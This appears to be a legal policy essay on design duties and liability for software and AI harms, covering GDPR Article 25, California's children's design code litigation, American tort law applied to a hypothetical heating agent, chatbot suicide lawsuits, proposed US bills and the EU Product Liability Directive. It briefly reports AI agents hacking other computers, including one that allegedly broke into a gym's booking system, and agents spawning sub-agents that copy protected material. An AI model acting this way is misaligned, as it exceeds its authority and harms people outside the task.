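Lee Bygrave, a law professor in Oslo, predicted in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017) that Article 25 of the GDPR would have little influence on how engineers build systems. Bygrave found its goals and methods unclear, its language unlike that of engineers, and its incentives weak. The article binds data controllers but only encourages the makers of the software they use, so a school that buys a homework app can be legally responsible for a design it cannot change.

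Ari Waldman, an American law professor, focuses more on what happens inside companies. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers and found that many thought of privacy only as security or as giving users notice, and that privacy staff often had little part in design decisions. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argues that regulators and courts accept companies' policies, assessments and audit trails as proof of compliance.

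The best reply to both comes from Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), which predates the GDPR. They interviewed corporate privacy officers in five countries and found the most serious programmes in Germany and the United States, where broad duties and active regulators left companies unsure what compliance required. Detailed rules elsewhere tended to produce box-ticking. This supports vague duties, but privacy officers may not know how little of their programme reaches the software, the gap that Waldman found.

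Two studies of websites partly support the critics, though neither isolates the effect of Article 25. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined the cookie pop-ups of 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimum legal conditions, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors in the week after the GDPR took effect, but the overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018.

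Children's settings changed more. In *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives* (2024), Steve Wood, a former British privacy regulator, counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. The most, 42, came in 2021, when Britain began to enforce a children's design code. The code turned the GDPR's general duties into 15 standards, including high-privacy defaults. A group that had campaigned for the code helps run the centre that published the count, and the announcements don't show that any child became safer. Still, the timing suggests that companies respond more to a specific code than to a general article, as Bygrave would expect.

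### Free speech and California's design code

California modelled its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 on the British code. But American companies can challenge design rules under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, did so before the Act took effect, and a federal court blocked the whole Act in 2023.

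On appeal in 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept the block on only part of the law, mainly a duty to write impact assessments. That duty regulated companies' speech by making them give opinions on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The ACLU of Northern California welcomed the ruling in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* and emphasised that privacy rules that don't depend on content often survive legal challenges.

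The trial court blocked the whole Act again in 2025, and on the second appeal the Ninth Circuit raised a different objection. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), it kept the block on the Act's limits on manipulative design and the use of children's data, because they relied on terms such as "materially detrimental" and "best interests of children". A company could not tell whether sleep loss or hurt feelings counted, and might be in breach if one child among millions was harmed. California pointed out that family courts apply a "best interests" test all the time. The judges replied that a family court has the facts about one particular child, while a company would have to predict what is good for every child who might use its product.

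The court lifted the rest of the block, and the duty to give children high-privacy default settings took effect on April 3, 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026). NetChoice has never challenged that duty individually, according to Marmor's *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026). The duty's weak point is an exception that lets a company use a less private setting if it shows a compelling reason that this is in the "best interests of children", a phrase the court found too vague elsewhere. But a company can avoid the exception by leaving the account private. Penalties reach $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation, so a wrong default for 100,000 children could cost $250 million.

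NetChoice counts the ruling as a victory because five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, supports the Act and sees the ruling as a guide to drafting future laws. Other California laws on design features have had equally mixed results.

| What the law requires | Main objection | Position in early December 2026 |
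|---|---|---|
| Assess and report risks to children | Makes companies judge content | Blocked |
| Limit uses of children's data and manipulative design | Too vague | Blocked |
| Estimate users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children | May require judging content | In force, and back before the trial court |
| Give children high-privacy defaults | No separate challenge | In force |
| Hide like counts from minors by default | Restricts speech | Probably unconstitutional as applied to NetChoice's members |
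| Get parents' consent before showing minors algorithmic feeds | Restricts speech | A judge refused to block it in August 2026 |
| Keep endless scrolling and autoplay from under-16s | Restricts speech and conflicts with a federal shield for websites | Due January 1, 2027, with three lawsuits pending |

Hiding like counts and hiding an account are technically similar defaults, but a like count is information the platform publishes. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found that requiring platforms to hide like counts by default probably violates the First Amendment. The judge in the August case did not regard algorithms that pick "interesting" content as protected speech, according to Law360's summary, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Google, Meta and TikTok are now challenging the ban on endless scrolling on free-speech grounds, as Smalley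 (2026) reports in *Social media giants sue California to overturn law shielding kids*.

A lawsuit by the states may change the same products sooner. In August 2026 Meta agreed to redesign parts of Instagram and Facebook and to pay $17 billion, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), or up to $18 billion, according to *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* (Ortutay, 2026). The settlement needed court approval, but because Meta had agreed to the terms, it avoids a constitutional fight over whether the state could impose them.

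### What carries over to AI

Safe defaults should transfer well to AI. A law could require that an AI agent start with permission to read its user's calendar but ask before it spends money or sends files to a stranger. An inspector could check this almost as easily as whether a new TikTok account is private. But while ordinary software keeps the account private, a model may ignore an instruction to ask first, so the approval step would have to be outside the model, for instance in the payment system.

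The slow enforcement of privacy law is a worse fit for AI. The Irish decisions came about three to six years after the conduct, while AI developers often replace a model within a year. An authority that took as long would often be judging a model no longer in use. Privacy regulators could also learn from each data leak before the next case, which is a poor approach to an AI risk that might cause a catastrophe the first time it occurs.

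Bygrave's complaint about who bears the duty applies less to AI, because the EU's AI Act puts its main design duties on the provider that builds the system. Waldman's complaint applies more, because a developer's safety plan may describe tests that outsiders can't repeat, whereas a privacy regulator can at least see whether an account is public.

In the United States, a duty to build a shutdown control or keep a log resembles the default-settings rule, since neither depends on what the system says. Rules about a chatbot's answers are more open to legal challenge. In September 2026 California required AI companies to build guardrails against teen suicide and self-harm, as Law360 reports in *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*. Suicide is a far more definite harm than damage to "well-being", which should help the state defend the law against a claim of vagueness,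 but a company could still argue that the state is regulating speech. The safety plans required by California's SB 53 are probably easier to challenge than a shutdown control but harder to challenge than rules about answers. Like the blocked impact assessments, they make a company put its opinion of a risk in writing, but the risk is catastrophe rather than a child's exposure to harmful material.

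## What an injured person must prove in American courts

No federal law gives people a general right to damages when an AI system injures them, so they have to rely on ordinary tort law, which differs from state to state and which judges developed long before AI. The Trump administration thinks existing law is enough. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former head of White House AI policy, argue that it would work better than new rules.

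In a negligence case, the plaintiff (the person suing) must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind. In a product liability case, the plaintiff can prove a defect in the product instead of a breach. The plaintiff must show that each element is more likely true than not.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages home heating. A customer leaving for a January holiday asks it to cut the energy bill as far as possible, and the agent turns the heating off. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water does $20,000 of damage to the flat below, where the neighbour has never heard of the company.

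### Duty, and whether software is a product

The company probably owes the neighbour a duty of care, because a heating failure in winter foreseeably damages other people's homes. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable when they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay.

Product liability also raises the question of whether software is a product, because it traditionally covered only tangible goods. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court treated the physical book as a product, but not the ideas in it, which were the basis of their claim. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the most common answer in 2024 was still that software is a product only if it is part of a physical one.

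*Garcia v. Character Technologies* weakened that answer a year later. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. The ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeals court will review it, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families for an undisclosed sum.

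Judges in the lawsuits over social media design have disagreed about whether product liability claims can proceed. In 2023 a California state judge dismissed those claims but allowed the negligence claims. A federal judge examined the apps feature by feature and allowed product liability claims over some features, such as weak parental controls.

The first plaintiff to reach a verdict in the California cases won by proving negligence. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed apps she had used since childhood, and awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million in penalties for misleading consumers about safety. By August, Meta had agreed to the multibillion-dollar state settlement described in the previous section.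 Plaintiffs can therefore win damages without establishing that software is a product. The main disadvantage of not establishing this is that they have to prove carelessness.

### How much care is reasonable

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

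*B < P × L*

The right comparison is between the cost of one more precaution and the harm it would prevent. Suppose the agent controls the heating in 100,000 homes and, without safeguards, 50 of them would flood a neighbour each winter, causing $20,000 in damage each time. The company considers three precautions in turn.

| Precaution | Extra cost per winter | Further floods prevented | Loss prevented | Careless to leave it out? |
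|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat refuses to go below 8°C | $200,000 | 45 | $900,000 | Yes |
| Phone alert before a hard frost | $30,000 | 2 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Leak sensor in every home | $5,000,000 | 3 | $60,000 | No |

The burden includes any loss of usefulness. If the 8°C limit stopped thousands of customers from heating their homes as they wanted, a court should add that loss to the $200,000. For a chatbot, lost usefulness may be the largest part of the burden, since a filter that blocks dangerous medical answers will also block some good ones. But jurors rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually just ask them what a reasonably careful company would have done.

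For new AI systems, *P* is the hard number to estimate. Before the first winter, the company's engineers might in good faith have put the risk at one flood per 100,000 homes. The expected loss would then have been $20,000, and even the thermostat limit would not have seemed worth its cost. After 50 floods, nobody could defend that estimate. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), makes the same point about AI agents that break into other companies' computers. The first developer could say it didn't know its agents might do that, but after three or four incidents no developer can. Negligence law therefore gets stricter as accidents accumulate, which doesn't help the first victims.

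Courts also look at what other companies do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. AI safety standards are still forming, so a developer can more easily argue that its own practice was normal.

### Two tests for a defective design

A plaintiff who sues over the design of a product faces one of two tests, depending on the state.

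Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The neighbour would easily meet this test, because nobody expects a heating system to freeze the pipes. The test works less well for a chatbot that gradually encourages a user's delusions over 3,000 messages, since most people have no settled idea of how safe such a conversation should be. California courts reserve the test for matters that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Another weakness is that expectations can fall, so if everyone learns that chatbots give bad advice, one that does so is no longer less safe than people expect.

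Under the other test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. This test is close to the Hand formula, but the plaintiff has to name the better design. California lets plaintiffs use either test, and its version of this one requires the manufacturer to prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks.

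The most convincing alternative designs for an agent are limits outside the model, like the thermostat that will not go below 8°C whatever instruction it receives. A payment system could require the user's approval above $100, or a coding agent could run on a machine with no internet connection. These limits are inexpensive, other products already have them, and an expert can demonstrate them in court.

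In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the alternative design could be a version of ChatGPT that ends conversations about self-harm and directs the user to a crisis line. Adam Raine's parents sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, who had talked with ChatGPT for months, died by suicide. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text. The alternative would have used tools the company already had. OpenAI could reply that cutting off a suicidal person may also be dangerous, so the family would need evidence that the alternative is safer overall, perhaps from doctors or from tests of the two designs.

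It would be much harder to argue that OpenAI should have trained the model differently. Retraining can change thousands of unrelated answers, and a jury can't examine a model that nobody has built. An older version of the same model, or a competitor's model, would be better evidence.

Similar suits followed, including seven filed on one day in November 2025. In December 2025, the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son filed a suit claiming that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. Like the neighbour, she was a bystander. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, from the second half of 2026, counted a dozen suits against OpenAI over deaths, mental distress and "dangerous public nuisance".

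### Causation when nobody can see inside

The plaintiff must show that the defect or the carelessness caused the injury. If the boiler would have broken down that night anyway, the missing temperature limit did not cause the injury, and the neighbour's claim against the company fails.

Causation is harder to prove with language models because the same prompt can produce different answers. An expert could replay a harmful conversation 1,000 times with and without a proposed safeguard. Suppose the model gives the dangerous answer in 12% of the runs without the safeguard and 1% with it. The safeguard prevents 11 out of every 12 dangerous answers, so there is about a 92% chance that it would have prevented this one, and the plaintiff can prove causation. If the safeguard only cuts the rate to 7%, the chance is 42% and the plaintiff loses. A developer could therefore leave out a cheap safeguard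 that would have spared hundreds of people and pay none of them. The replay also requires the exact version of the model, which the developer may have retired.

A plaintiff must also prove that the dangerous answer caused an injury. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for a suicide, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death.

An injured person can sometimes prove that an AI system was defective even when its workings are opaque. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong with it without looking at the underlying data. Similarly, the neighbour can point out that a heating agent that works properly doesn't let pipes freeze. This reasoning is more useful when the behaviour is obviously wrong than when a careful human might have done the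 same, as with some loan refusals or medical suggestions.

Surviving records can settle the matter. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs' experts recovered crash data from the car's computer after Tesla said it could not find the data. A logging duty like the one in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act would make plaintiffs less dependent on luck.

### Several contributors, and users who misuse the system

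The heating agent may combine one company's model, another's app and a third's cloud servers, and the customer chose the instruction, so each can blame the others. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they ask models to do.

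*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how this can leave nobody liable. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, because the law doesn't recognise them as persons. The user only asked for a report, and the developer can point out that its product has many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine how the agent pursued its goal, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and trace responsibility back to the people who made those choices. Their example concerns copyright, where the rules on indirect responsibility are narrow. A plaintiff has more options in negligence, because they can accuse several companies of separate careless decisions.

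Juries can also divide the blame, as the Tesla case shows. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Tesla's Autopilot when he reached down for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was meant for and done more to check that drivers were watching the road. Tesla replied that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

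Misuse by a user therefore usually protects a developer only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and developers have made that harder to argue by publishing warnings about how people might misuse their models. States may still disagree, and van der Merwe and colleagues compare the question with lawsuits against gun makers, where some courts refused to impose liability even for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI used a version of the misuse defence against the Raines in November 2025, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use by getting around safeguards. A jury might well decide that it was highly foreseeable that a teenager would get around a popular chatbot's safeguards.

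A developer has a stronger defence if someone else altered its model. If a criminal downloads an open model and removes its safeguards, the developer can argue that the harmful version was a different product. The plaintiff would then have to argue that publishing a model with removable safeguards was itself careless.

California's AB 316 stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted on its own (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*), but the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

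### Which losses count

The final step is easy for the neighbour because tort law has always covered damaged property. It also covers physical injury and death. It allows much less recovery for purely financial losses and emotional distress, partly because one mistake can cause small losses to a huge number of people.

Much of the harm from AI agents may fall outside the well-protected categories. Axios describes an Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a gym's booking system to get him into a full fitness class, bumping another customer. The agent's conduct was bad, but the other customer lost only an hour of exercise. If an agent copies a company's files without damaging them, the company may spend heavily on an investigation and find that a court won't treat the incident as property damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that harm to elections or public debate doesn't easily give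 any particular person a claim.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would remove several of these obstacles. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. The comparison fits the heating agent well but a chatbot less closely, because a toy car behaves the same way for every child, while a chatbot's answers depend partly on what the user types.

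The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would classify every AI system as a product and let injured people sue in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a condition that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Financial, reputational and psychological injuries would count. The definition of a design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't avoid liability by saying that nobody had designed the behaviour.

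Under the bill, a plaintiff who alleges careless design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A developer would also be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous product, but it is unclear whether that claim requires proof of an alternative design too. Plaintiffs without a good alternative would presumably try the strict liability claim first. Courts could also infer a defect from the accident itself, much as Lior suggests for the red light.

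The company that deploys a system would normally be dismissed from the case if the developer can pay. It would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it, and it would be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This protects victims well, but a small business that uses a foreign start-up's model could have to pay for a defect it couldn't have found. The bill would also void contract terms that waive a user's rights.

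The Act's definition of AI is too broad. It covers software that uses any "algorithmic or computational methods" to make or assist decisions, which could include an ordinary tax calculator. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the Act would also apply to any suit filed after it passes, regardless of when the harm occurred. This would help people who have already been harmed, but it can't make anyone's past conduct more careful. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and has not become law.

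### Reckless design and reckless deployment

Hawley's newer bill with Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, deals only with hacking. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, generally requires proof that a person knowingly or intentionally gained unauthorised access. If an agent breaks into a computer on its own, prosecutors may find no such person. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he wouldn't look to the current law to bring charges in these cases. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and no one would be liable.

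The senators' AI Agent Accountability Act, announced at the start of October 2026, would make both developers and the people who run agents liable under civil and criminal law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as already introduced, but LaCasse, writing a day later in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, says the senators plan to introduce it.

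Hawley presents the bill as punishing firms for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, but the standard for developers, as Mills reports it, is lower. They would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, what their system could do and failed to install reasonable safeguards, which is close to ordinary negligence. Operators would be liable only if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss, so they would be harder to convict than developers.

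This rule is sensible for damages, because the developer can usually do more to limit an agent's hacking skills. But it is harsh for criminal charges, because an engineer could be prosecuted over a risk he should have noticed but didn't, in a field where experts disagree about what safeguards are reasonable. Congress could keep the looser standard for civil suits and require real recklessness for criminal charges. The bill would not help the neighbour, because the heating agent did not hack anyone.

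### Who should pay

Most people in this debate agree that a user who orders an AI system to commit fraud should be liable for it. They disagree about accidents and about developers who took reasonable care.

Some want developers to pay for harm regardless of fault. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, from October 2026, would make developers strictly liable for harm, Stanciuc reports. It is meant to help third parties sue when agents harm them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Under such a rule, the neighbour wouldn't need an expert to design a better thermostat. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended a narrower version to the Senate. LaCasse describes it as strict liability for serious physical injury or death linked to an AI cyber incident.

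The main objection to strict liability is that developers don't receive all the benefits of a useful system. If a medical model saves 100 lives and causes two deaths, a developer that must pay for the deaths but can charge little for the lives saved may withdraw it. Ohm's limit reduces this danger by excluding many small claims, but it also excludes most hacking, in which victims tend to lose data and money. Strict liability makes more sense for injuries to bystanders, who had no say in the system's use and may not have benefited from it.

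Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. He expects courts to stay with negligence, which he said can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. He is probably right about the courts, but that is not an argument against imposing strict liability by statute. Computer security is only a partly encouraging precedent, because victims of data breaches have often struggled to prove any loss. Negligence also works poorly while nobody knows what reasonable care requires, and Calo acknowledges that the norms are still emerging.

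Treating an AI agent like an employee might make a new strict liability rule unnecessary. An employer has to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if the employer was careful. But LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the employer is liable only if the employee has broken a legal duty, and an AI agent has none. Courts could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless. That question is easy to answer for the frozen pipes, but courts would still have to decide whether the developer or the customer is the employer.

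The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in many AI companies, wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. This is reasonable when the user is the wrongdoer. A developer can't foresee every fraud, and holding it liable for all of them would be like holding a knife maker liable for stabbings. But nobody used the agent harmfully in the case of the frozen pipes. The customer wanted a lower bill, and only the companies that built the system could have added a temperature limit for all 100,000 homes at once. As agents make more decisions themselves, more accidents will happen without anyone using them harmfully.

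Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, would give contracts a larger role in deciding who bears the risk. Contracts suit a bank that buys an agent from a large developer. Both sides have lawyers, and the bank knows which of its accounts the agent can reach. It can pay more for a stronger guarantee or accept the risk in return for a discount, and the two sides can settle in advance what a jury would otherwise decide years later. A consumer who clicks "I agree" can't negotiate terms like these, and a 14-year-old can usually cancel a contract anyway. Contracts can settle how the heating company and its suppliers divide the cost of the flood, but they can't take away the neighbour's right to claim compensation, because the neighbour never signed one.

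## Europe's rules on liability for defective software and AI

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), better known as the new Product Liability Directive, treats all software as a product, including AI systems, whether people install it or use it online. The neighbour whose flat flooded would therefore not have to establish that a heating agent is a product, as they might in an American court. If a defect injures someone, the maker is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution.

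Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. As of December 5, the deadline has not passed. If a country misses it, victims there will have weaker claims, because people generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until it is part of national law. Courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the late government may owe compensation.

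The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, according to *Liability for defective products*, an official summary from the European Parliament. A chatbot launched in November therefore stays under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. It would probably come under the new rules if its developer substantially modified it. An update that let the chatbot spend its users' money would probably count as a substantial modification, but a routine bug fix would not.

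### Who has to pay

An injured person can sue the manufacturer, which for an AI system means its developer or a company that sells it under its own brand. If a defective component caused the harm, the component's maker is also liable. A faulty language model inside a heating app, for example, could make both the app's manufacturer and the model's developer liable. A business that substantially modifies a system without the developer's involvement becomes the manufacturer of the new version.

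If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product. A shop is liable only if it can't name one of these companies or its own supplier within a month. These rules work best for physical goods. An American developer that sells access to a model from its own website may have no importer or warehouse in Europe. Unless it has appointed a representative, as the AI Act sometimes requires, the victim may have to enforce any judgment in the United States.

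Each company liable for the damage may have to pay for all of it, and the victim's compensation isn't reduced because a third party helped cause the damage. In the Florida Autopilot case, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own share. Under the directive, the maker of a defective car would owe the victims full compensation and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. The victim's own carelessness can still reduce the award, but a contract can't.

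The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a paid product is liable for its defects. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services.

### Defects in systems that learn

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. The public-expectation test resembles the American consumer-expectations test, and the claimant doesn't have to propose a better design. Courts consider foreseeable uses of the product, including by children and careless users. A warning doesn't make a dangerous product safe, so a notice that a chatbot makes mistakes won't protect its developer. The release of a safer model doesn't prove that the old one was defective.

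Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that AI fits badly into the usual test because it exhibits "behavior", and the law sets standards of behaviour for people and companies but not for products (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026). The directive addresses part of this problem by requiring courts to take into account a product's ability to learn after its release. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm.

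A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. But a developer can't use this defence if the defect comes from an update or a learning algorithm under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

Statistical errors are harder to judge. Suppose a program that reads scans misses 3% of tumours while radiologists miss 5%. A patient whose tumour the program missed still has a real grievance. A court could compare the program with doctors or with rival programs, or consider whether any competent reader would have caught this particular tumour. The directive allows all three approaches, and courts in different countries may well choose differently until the EU Court of Justice rules.

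The directive also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021, under the old rules, the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice hurt her foot, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Developers will cite that ruling if a chatbot gives the same advice, but the case would be harder to decide, because software composes the answer on the spot and the directive covers harm that software causes when it runs.

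A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, though countries may restrict this defence. AI companies often can't explain what their models do, but their own ignorance doesn't meet this test. Researchers have known for years that models invent facts and ignore instructions, so the defence will probably help only with a new kind of failure. A company that still controls its product may also lose the defence once others have reported the failure.

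### Losses that count

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't qualify on their own, though a victim may be able to claim for them under other laws.

The rules for people who work at home are slightly odd. Property counts if its owner uses it at least partly for private purposes, but data don't count if the owner uses them even partly for work. Suppose the downstairs neighbour is a freelance translator with these losses:

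| Loss | Amount | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Floors and furniture | €14,000 | Yes |
| Laptop for translating and watching films | €1,500 | Yes |
| Printer used only for work | €2,000 | No |
| Recovering family photos from the laptop | €800 | Yes |
| Recovering clients' documents from the laptop | €1,200 | No |
| Fee lost because she missed a deadline | €3,000 | Depends on national law |

She would recover €16,300 of her €22,500 loss, and possibly the fee. The fee is arguably not a purely financial loss, because she lost it when the water ruined her laptop, but each country has its own rules for calculating compensation. If she had a free backup of the photos, she would get nothing for them.

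### Evidence and presumptions

Claimants must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but much of the evidence may be on the defendant's servers. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose its relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents from existing records. The court can also require the evidence to be presented in a way the claimant can understand, such as a readable timeline instead of ten gigabytes of logs. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them.

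The duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant has. A developer that never recorded its agent's actions has no log to disclose, so developers can benefit from poor record-keeping unless another law requires the log.

In five situations, the court presumes part of the claimant's case, and the defendant can then try to disprove it.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
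| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The last presumption matters most for AI, and the recitals mention machine learning as a source of difficulty. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove.

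The presumption will help claimants more in some countries than in others. A German judge normally has to be certain enough to silence reasonable doubt. The 92% chance in the replayed-conversation example might not meet that standard, but it would surely make the missing safeguard a likely cause. In Ireland, where any probability over 50% is enough, the presumption adds little unless "likely", which the directive doesn't define, means a probability of 50% or less.

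### One claim, from flood to judgment

Suppose a German company launches the heating agent in 2027, using an American developer's model. The same accident happens in January 2028. A customer going on holiday asks for a lower bill, and a burst pipe ruins the translator's flat.

She has three years to sue from the day she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. She sues the German company, which she can do without having signed a contract with it. A plumber's report and weather records make her claim plausible, so the court orders the company to disclose the agent's commands, its update history and any complaints about similar floods. The court refuses her request for all the model's training data, because she doesn't need it to show why the heating went off.

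The records show that the original agent could not set the temperature below 8°C, and that an update in November 2027 removed the limit. The translator argues that this was an obvious malfunction. The company replies that the agent did what the customer asked, but asking for a lower bill doesn't mean accepting burst pipes. If the judge doesn't find the malfunction obvious, the translator can prove the defect in the ordinary way by arguing that the public expects a heating system to protect against frost. Unlike in an American negligence case, she doesn't have to show that the company was careless or that the limit was worth its cost.

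Flooding is typical of this defect, so the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. The company could rebut this by proving that the boiler had broken down anyway, but its own records show the boiler restarting normally when the customer came home. The company can't rely on the agent having been safe at launch, because it controlled the update. Nor can it argue that the defect was undiscoverable given the scientific knowledge of the time, because it was already known that water freezes. The customer's instruction doesn't reduce what the company owes the neighbour.

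The court awards €16,300, plus whatever German law allows for the lost fee. The company could try to recover some of this from the American developer but would probably fail, because the missing limit was in the company's own software and the model was not defective.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

Companies can't bring claims like the translator's, and neither can people whose only loss is financial. They have to rely on national laws that usually require proof of fault. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault easier to prove when AI was involved.

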